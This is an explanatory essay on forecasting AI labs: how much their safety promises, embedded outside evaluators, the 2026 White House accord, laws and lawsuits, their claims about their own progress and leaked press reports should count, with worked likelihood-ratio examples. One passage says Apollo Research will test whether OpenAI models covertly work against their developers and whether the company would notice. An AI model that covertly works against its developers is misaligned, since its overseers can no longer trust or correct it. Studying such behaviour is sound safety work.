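On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised "employee-like access" the same day. The promise of such access was unusually easy to check, because people know roughly what an employee can see.

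Within weeks, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess. Choosing a business partner is weak evidence that Anthropic wants harsh scrutiny, though it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

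Both labs then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said the labs were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information.

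On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves which staff it can freely talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
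| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors have less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors will check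 whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". His firing gave him reason to be critical, but he also knew how the evaluators had worked. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

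The programme is still a real change. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described inviting outside experts to test the company's models. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days on site, or 18 working days in total. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or roughly 500 working days if they are all full time.

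The most useful term for a forecaster may be Apollo's right to explain what it could not check. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which gives readers much more information than an ordinary redaction would. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights.

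A forecaster's score would have depended on her wording. "OpenAI will agree to host outside assessors by the end of 2026" was true by mid-November, but "OpenAI will give outside assessors employee-level access" was false on the terms it announced. The assessments will take longer to judge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo's four-month assessment will run into 2027. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, also says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about how models behave in other settings.

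### The 2026 White House accord

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four parts are internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It does not name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

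According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said its four agreements also supported its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, because the accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, calls only for "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The same programme fits the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge.

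A vague promise is easier to keep, so keeping it is weaker evidence. If 90% of labs that welcome scrutiny would sign up at least one outside evaluator within two months, and 70% of other labs would too, OpenAI's agreements have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. For granting full employee-level access, those percentages might have been 40% and 5%, a ratio of 8.

President Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days later, on 1 February 2027. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until they are codified, a company that ignores the accord risks little more than embarrassment.

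### What changes when a law applies

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example of tied hands, a lab could earn $80 million by skipping its safety tests and had a 25% chance of being caught. Its expected fine for a first violation would be at most $250,000, which would not deter it unless customers also left.

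The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for makers of general-purpose models who break its rules, which include assessing and reducing serious risks from the most powerful models. For a lab with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. A 25% chance of paying it would cost $300 million on average, well above the $80 million gain. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but the same chance of a fine one-third as large would still cost $100 million on average.

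Legal deadlines can also slip. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, though some of the rules had been due to take effect in August 2026. A forecaster should therefore put the probability that a legal deadline will hold below 100%, even after the law has passed.

A law that applies to every lab makes good conduct more likely, but also makes it weaker evidence that a lab cares about safety. Suppose half of labs care about safety. Without a law, 90% of them publish their test results, and so do 30% of the others. The forecast that a given lab will publish is 60%, and labs that care are 3 times as likely to publish as labs that don't. With a law, the figures might be 95% and 85%. The forecast then rises to 90%, but labs that care are only 1.1 times as likely to publish, because most of the others are publishing too.

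Courts may also attach penalties to promises that were voluntary when labs made them. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a court to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. OpenAI says it is being singled out for a problem that every major lab has found.

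The suit came on the day OpenAI announced its assessors, but it can't have prompted the agreement with Transluce, whose own announcement is dated three days earlier. OpenAI may have known the suit was coming, though, so a forecaster might still suspect that legal pressure produced the programme.

OpenAI has also made binding promises to state officials. When California and Delaware allowed it to restructure as a public benefit corporation, they obtained 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. This is a stronger commitment than a blog post because an attorney general can act on a breach. However, outsiders will rarely know what directors considered.

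### Precision, deadlines, checkers and penalties

| Promise | Precise? | Deadline | Outside checker | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly not | None | None | Public evidence for 53% of indicators by the end of 2024 |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing | A number, but no way to count it | July 2027 | None | Team disbanded in 2024 |
| Seoul frameworks | Yes | February 2025 | Anyone can look | Ten of 16 by March 2025, one a draft |
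| Anthropic's pause | Partly | None | None who could enforce it | Dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's employee-like access | Yes | None | The evaluators | Narrower access |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | None | One that each company chooses | OpenAI signed four assessors |

Six cases are too few to give each feature its own likelihood ratio, and the cases differ in many other ways. The evidence is strongest for combining a deadline with a result that anyone can check, because labs rushed to publish before the Paris summit. Precision alone did not make labs keep their word, but it let outsiders see that the assessors would have less access than employees as soon as OpenAI published its terms in November. Nobody can say for certain what happened to the less precisely defined 20%.

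None of the six promises came with a fixed penalty, so we can't tell from them how much one would have helped. Based on simple arithmetic, a penalty probably has to be large compared with the gain from breaking the promise to deter a lab. The EU's maximum fine is large enough by this measure, but New York's is not. If California wins its case, labs will have reason to worry about the promises they have already published and to make the next ones vaguer.

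## How far should a lab's claims about its own progress move a forecast?

A court may punish a lab for breaking a safety promise, but a lab that sincerely makes a wrong forecast risks little more than embarrassment. Labs make many forecasts, and they also announce what their newest models can do before outsiders have used them. When nobody can check these claims, they are cheap talk. A forecaster still can't ignore them, because the labs have seen models that she hasn't.

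### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to be right

A lab that predicts fast progress gives investors a reason to pay for its next training run and researchers a reason to join. With regulators, a lab may predict fast progress to persuade them that its technology is vital to the country, or slow progress to persuade them that strict rules are unnecessary.

But labs also know things that outsiders don't. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had "resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems" in mathematics, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts in October, but the model was still not public on 29 November, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) appeared. By then, anyone who judged AI's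 mathematical ability from released models was about two months behind.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to a breakthrough within a year, and a lab then predicts it. If labs would make that prediction in 90% of cases where the breakthrough is coming and 30% of cases where it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3 and her forecast rises to 14%. For a breakthrough five years away, the ratio should be closer to 1, because seeing a model a few months ahead of the public ones helps much less in predicting the distant future.

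### "90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

The two deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced", a much bolder claim than one about Anthropic's own programmers.

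| What "the code" means | Was AI writing 90% of it by September 2025? |
|---|---|
| All new code in the world | No |
| Code that Anthropic added to its products and systems | Probably not |
| All code at Anthropic, including scripts used once and thrown away | Possibly |

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (late 2025) estimated that AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, and a larger share of single-use scripts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. On the middle reading, then, Amodei was still not clearly right eight months after his deadline.

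Amodei gave no probability for the code forecast, but he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident of another forecast in the same talk. If we assume 75% for the code forecast, his Brier score is 0.56 if it was false and 0.06 if it was true, so whether he did very badly or very well depends on the definition used. His second forecast can't be scored because it only said that something "may" happen, which is consistent with either outcome.

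Amodei's forecast looks better on the same numbers if we ask whose forecast was closer. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anyone who dismissed his forecast as hype would have missed the change entirely, and would have done well to expect the share to pass 80% about a year later than he implied.

Redwood Research also doubts that the share of code written by AI is worth forecasting. When AI was writing perhaps most of Anthropic's code, employees said it made them only 20–40% faster. A forecaster interested in productivity should therefore give little weight to that share, whoever is right about it.

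### Powerful AI by early 2027

In the same month, Anthropic sent the White House's science office a set of policy recommendations that said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei described much the same systems at the Council on Foreign Relations but expected them in "another two years, three years, maybe four years", or between March 2027 and March 2029. His earliest date is about the latest date in the written forecast. Someone who scores only the written forecast may therefore judge Anthropic wrong two years before the spoken range ends.

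In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That error is small when looking back over a decade, but it could span the whole period of a forecast made in March 2025 about early 2027.

An author at Redwood Research tried to make the written forecast precise enough to be proved wrong. He took "powerful AI" to mean systems that could do virtually all AI research without human help, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the great majority of remote office jobs. He would count the forecast as wrong if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%.

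With those two probabilities, a failure would be weak evidence that the sceptic's judgement is better, with a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9. A success would be stronger evidence that Anthropic's is better, with a ratio of 0.50/0.06, or about 8. Someone who initially trusted both equally would be 65% confident in the sceptic after a failure and 89% confident in Anthropic after a success.

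Anthropic published no intermediate forecasts, so the Redwood Research author also worked out what its timeline would have required. On his timeline, by September 2026 AI would make research engineers about five times as fast and would complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months. OpenAI's claims that month were far more modest. Although they concern a different company, they make it less likely that the industry was on course to meet Anthropic's forecast for the beginning of 2027.

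### OpenAI marks its own work

In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman set a target of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 OpenAI was calling the goal an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks of a few days. On 6 September the company announced that it had succeeded.

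OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is easier to satisfy than one requiring the system to be "autonomous", because the tasks are well-defined and a human directs the work. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so a system that finishes one three-day task in ten could meet it.

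OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. If 50 of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 30 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 71%, but the true rate could be as low as 50%.

By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. eWeek points out that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The spending is somewhat better evidence, because a lab short of computing power has a reason not to waste it on useless agents, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

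| Question about September 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI say that it had built a research intern? | Yes |
| Did it meet its own September definition? | Yes, by its own measurements |
| Could the system do research tasks of a few days without help? | Doubtful, since most successes at shorter tasks needed help |
| Did an outsider confirm the result? | No |

If a lab that met its target would announce success 95% of the time, and a lab that just missed would do so 50% of the time, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. The figure for interventions deserves more weight, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it was.

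### Which claims can outsiders check?

| Claim | Who can check it | How long a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Anyone who knows the literature | Hours or days |
| GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize, which ran the test | None needed after publication |
| A theorem with a machine-checked proof | A computer for the proof, a mathematician for the statement | Often hours or days |
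| A theorem with an ordinary proof | A few specialists | Months or years |
| OpenAI has a research intern | Only OpenAI | Outsiders have no way to start |

Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten that were "listed as open". OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, restated this as "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. On Bloom's site, "open" means that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

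The error lasted only a short time because Weil had named a list of problems and Bloom, who kept the list, saw the claim. Nobody outside OpenAI is in a similar position to check its claim about its research intern. Before forecasters treat the lack of a refutation as evidence for a claim, they should check whether anyone could have refuted it.

The episode was evidence about OpenAI's carefulness and hardly any evidence about what AI would soon be able to do. Some commentators overreacted, including Olson (2025), who wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the company's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". Finding the papers was itself useful, as The Decoder pointed out. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 180, this time with machine-checked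 proofs. Epoch AI has since built a test from 68 Erdős problems that had no known solution in August 2026, which removes the confusion about what "open" means.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, and both are correct.

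The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off. In that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness.

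Astra's 99.9% was widely compared with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage used this comparison. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. Changing the harness accounted for 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain.

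OpenAI had complained about the standard harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning. Anyone could repeat the experiment on those games, so readers didn't have to take the word of a company that was blaming the test for its low score. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

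A question such as "Will any model score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?" has opposite answers under the two harnesses. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different labs, while the other is closer to what customers get because OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT. Neither score shows whether Astra is artificial general intelligence, and ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

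### What a formal proof settles

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%, and that 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean. (Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.)

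Lean is a programming language for proofs that breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check each one. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms, and nobody has to trust the lab, the model or the reviewers on that point.

The theorem stated in Lean may still differ from the one the lab says it has proved. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a careless translator wrote "every even number above 2 and below 2", Lean would accept a proof, because no such number exists and the statement is trivially true. Real mistakes are subtler and occur in long definitions, where they are easy to miss.

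Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch varies by result. OpenAI's theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, takes nine lines to state and uses a standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. By contrast, Quanta Magazine reports that a May 2026 Meta paper that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks was "riddled with errors". Experts did accept Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September.

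A formal proof also does not show whether the result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes. Lean cannot establish whose ideas a proof uses, so it cannot settle the dispute over OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had drawn on their data and ideas, and OpenAI denied it.

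Results without a Lean proof are much less certain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but that is only what OpenAI found in a day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

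Suppose 80% of the claimed results are right, half of the right ones have a Lean proof, and 5% of the wrong ones have a Lean proof of a slightly different statement. A Lean proof then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the chance that a result is right from 80% to 98%. Without one, the chance falls to 68%. It falls further for a result that depends on others. OpenAI's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be 51%.

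These errors matter far less for a forecast of what AI can do in mathematics. Lean proofs cover about 156 of the 372 results, so even if half of the other 216 turned out to be wrong, about 264 would remain. A forecaster can update on the trend now but should wait for specialists to check any single theorem that matters to the forecast.

### Counting the failures

A list of successes means little without the number of attempts. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving. In October, OpenAI said it had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 it published are about 9% of the total. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%.

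The two rates may not be comparable, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to release the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the model fails on the hardest problems or at random. Knowing this would help them predict what the next model will solve.

When outsiders set a test, the number of questions is fixed from the start. In the second round of First Proof, mathematicians chose ten problems from their own unpublished research. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model got six or seven basically right. The sample is small, but nobody could leave the failures out of the count.

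### Statements against interest

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. This is a statement against interest, because a lab that raises money on the promise that AI will speed up AI research gains little by admitting it.

Suppose 40% of labs whose research had not doubled in speed would say so, and only 4% of labs whose research had doubled in speed would say the same. The admission has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises a forecaster's probability that the speed has not doubled from 50% to 91%. A claim that the speed has doubled is weaker evidence. If 80% of labs that had doubled their speed would announce it, and 40% of the others would claim it too, the ratio is 2, which raises the forecaster's probability that the speed has doubled from 50% to only 67%.

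The ratio of 10 holds only if the lab had no hidden motive, and Anthropic may have had one, since admitting that research is not speeding up out of control could calm regulators. If that motive led 20% of labs whose research pace had doubled to deny it, the ratio would fall from 10 to 2, the same as for a boast. But Amodei was also calling for the industry to slow down, and a large speed-up would have helped his case. Because these motives conflict, a ratio of perhaps 4 or 5 seems fair.

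The exact wording also matters, because a lab whose research had become 1.8 times as fast could truthfully report no doubling, and so could one that had doubled its pace briefly and then slowed. In the same month, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. That figure and the report of no doubling can both be true if the work that AI leads was not what had been limiting the pace of research.

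A lab's warnings about danger are often compatible with its interests, even though they seem to go against them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in the same week as the intern announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would slow down. A slowdown would reduce OpenAI's sales, but it could also preserve the company's lead. Customers who hear that a product is dangerously capable also learn that it is capable. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, found that a reputation for caution was helping Anthropic win business from large companies. A forecaster should ask what the speaker would lose if everyone believed the statement, which in these cases may be nothing.

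### When discounting goes too far

People who set the labs' optimism aside have also forecast poorly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on other questions) when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). AI systems did it in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

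Even careful forecasts based on public trends have underestimated the pace of progress. An author at Redwood Research extrapolated METR's measurements and expected AI to complete 16-hour software tasks half the time by the end of 2026. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and put it at 16 hours or more, though it warns that its tasks can't reliably measure times that long. The Redwood author was probably still right to doubt Anthropic's date for powerful AI, but on this measure progress was at least nine months ahead of his forecast.

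A forecaster who automatically halves the odds of anything a lab predicts would therefore have lost accuracy on questions about test scores. But labs should do best on test scores, because benchmarks have clear goals and quick marking, and labs can train for them. ARC Prize says its games have "a tightly bounded scope and format" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Success on one kind of test also doesn't guarantee success on another. Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

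The panels' errors are strong evidence that their next benchmark forecasts will be too low, but weaker evidence about when AI will replace most office workers, because firms may take years to use what a model can already do. A forecaster could reasonably start nearer to the labs' view than to the panels' when predicting a test score next year, but she has much less reason to when predicting jobs or economic growth.

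OpenAI's mathematics results weaken the reply somewhat, since the problems were unsolved and had no answer key. But computers can check answers more completely in mathematics than in any other subject, and labs have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for a business plan or a clinical trial.

### Do bets and shares make a forecast costly?

A public bet turns a forecast into a costly signal only if the stake is large for the person who makes it. Suppose a chief executive privately gives a breakthrough a 20% chance, but bets $10,000 at even odds that it will happen. The expected loss is $6,000. If the headlines bring in one extra investor, the gain is many times that loss.

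A bet's odds show only a limit on what the bettor believes. Someone who risks $1,000 to win $9,000 only has to think the event is more than 10% likely. The terms of a bet are therefore much more informative than its existence. Bets on extreme outcomes are also flawed because people who expect AI to kill everyone can't collect even if they're right, and people who expect it to make everybody rich may not care about the winnings.

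An employee with nearly all her wealth in a lab's shares has far more at stake than most bettors, and will lose a great deal if the lab fails. But she gains when other people believe in fast progress, whether or not it comes, and she can sell before they find out. Her holding suggests she believes in the company, but it is also a reason to distrust her public claims about it. If she keeps her shares when the lab lets staff sell, that would be better evidence than her forecasts, though people also sell to buy houses and hold on to avoid tax.

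A lab's purchases can show whether it acts on its forecasts. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy more computing power if such capable AI was so near. A lab can believe its forecast and still buy less than the forecast implies, because getting the timing wrong is risky. If it borrows to buy computing power for 2027 and the customers arrive in 2028, it may go bankrupt even though its view of the technology was nearly right. A lab that is 50% sure of a date should therefore spend less than one that is 90% sure, and its budget may be a more reliable guide to its confidence than its statements about what it expects.

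## How should unconfirmed reports be handled?

Much of the news about labs comes from unnamed sources. An unconfirmed report is a published claim that rests on such sources or on a leak, and that no named party or document has confirmed. Labs seldom publish their revenue, chip stocks or release plans, so forecasters would miss a great deal without these reports. But a forecaster who believed them all would have been wrong by about $20 billion on OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026.

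### A model of a source

Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, describe a source that may or may not be reliable. With probability r, the source tracks the truth, so it reports a claim if the claim is true and doesn't report it if the claim is false. Otherwise the source pays no attention to the facts and reports the claim with probability f, whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio of a report is then

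(r + (1 − r)f) / ((1 − r)f)

If r is 0.5 and f is 0.3, the ratio is 0.65/0.15, or about 4.3, which raises a prior of 30% to 65%. The table gives the ratio for other values of r and f.

| Chance that the source tracks the truth (r) | f = 0.05 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 21 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 81 | 14 | 7.7 |

The value of f matters as much as r, although people who argue about leaks mostly argue about r. It is low for a claim that nobody would guess by chance, such as an unusual code name, and high for a claim that everyone already expects or that the source wants others to believe. For example, an investor who hopes to sell shares in a lab may say that revenue is soaring regardless of what the accounts show.

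A detailed claim has a lower prior than a vague one. A lab is less likely to release a model on 12 December than at some point in December, though the exact date is also harder to guess correctly by luck. A forecaster who gives a report extra credit for its detail has to start from the lower prior.

The report should also change how much she trusts the source. Suppose her prior for the claim was only 5%, with r at 0.5 and f at 0.3. The report raises the probability of the claim to 19%, but it lowers the probability that the source tracks the truth from 50% to 14%, because a source that tracks the truth would rarely report something so unlikely. Until the claim is settled, she should treat the source's next story as weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 instead of 4.3.

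A source can be wrong for several reasons, and a single reliability rating doesn't distinguish between them. Schum (1994), in *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning*, asks separately whether witnesses believe what they say, whether they based that belief on the evidence, and whether they could observe accurately. Someone who leaks a figure from an investor meeting may be honest and still misunderstand what the figure measures.

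### When a second outlet runs the story

If a second outlet only repeats the first one's story, it would do so whether or not the claim is true, so its article has a ratio of 1. If it has found its own source and has the same r and f, the two reports together have a ratio of 4.3 × 4.3, or about 19.

Readers often can't tell whether the two outlets share a source, since both cite "people familiar with the matter". Suppose there is an even chance that they do, and that both outlets always publish a story they get from a shared source. Both reports then appear in 54% of cases where the claim is true and 8.6% of cases where it is false, a ratio of 6.2.

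| Second outlet | Combined ratio | Forecast from a 30% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the first story | 4.3 | 65% |
| Even chance of the same source | 6.2 | 73% |
| Found its own source | 19 | 89% |

Two people can also be separate sources without providing independent evidence. If two investors see the same slide showing revenue of $70 billion and describe it to different reporters, the resulting reports are good evidence about the slide, but they can't be better evidence about revenue than the slide itself.

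### Separate grades for source and content

Many intelligence services use the Admiralty code to grade the source and the information separately. A letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) describes the source, and a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) describes the information. F and 6 mean the analyst can't judge.

Separate grades let an analyst record that a good source has said something unlikely, or that a poor source has said something that fits everything else. The letter is a rough guide to the model's r, while the number depends on the prior and on other reports, so a forecaster who has already used a low prior shouldn't discount the report again because its number is poor. An F means the source is unknown, so it should get the average r for sources of its kind, which may be better than the r for an E.

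The labels are vague. *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) criticises such scales partly because analysts interpret phrases such as "usually reliable" differently. Writing down a probability avoids this problem.

### How often do press reports come true?

The best count of how often rumours come true is from company takeovers. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura traced 501 merger rumours from 2000 to 2011 back to the first article that reported each one. Within a year, 167 of the rumoured targets (33.3%) received a public bid.

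Two-thirds of the rumours were therefore wrong, but a rumour was still strong evidence of a bid. Suppose 4% of comparable companies receive a bid in an ordinary year, or odds of 0.042. After a rumour the odds are 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is about 12. A forecaster who dismissed merger rumours because most are wrong would have made worse forecasts than one who gave each a 33% chance of being right.

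The 33% also understates the share of articles that were true when published, since companies can hold real talks and then abandon them. A forecaster has to decide whether she is predicting the talks or the deal. She faces the same choice when the press reports that talks have stalled, as it did about Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, because stalled talks can restart.

Some features of an article helped predict whether a bid would follow. Accurate articles were more likely to give a price, discuss possible bidders and describe negotiations as advanced. Articles with words such as "maybe", "appears" and "conceivable" were less accurate. Older journalists were more accurate, as were those with a journalism degree and those who specialised in the target's industry.

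Rumours about famous companies were less likely to come true, and the same may hold for rumours about AI labs. Newspapers gain readers from a story about a well-known company even if the evidence is weak. In 1993 the Seattle Times asked on its front page whether General Electric could buy Boeing, the area's best-known employer, and no bid ever came. Few companies now attract more readers than OpenAI, so a forecaster might reasonably start by giving a rumour about it a lower probability than the average rumour.

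Investors noticed only some of these features. On the day of the rumour, share prices rose 6.7% for targets that later received a bid and 3.0% for the others, after adjusting for the wider market. The average rise was about 4.2%, and 1.4 percentage points of that disappeared over the next ten days.

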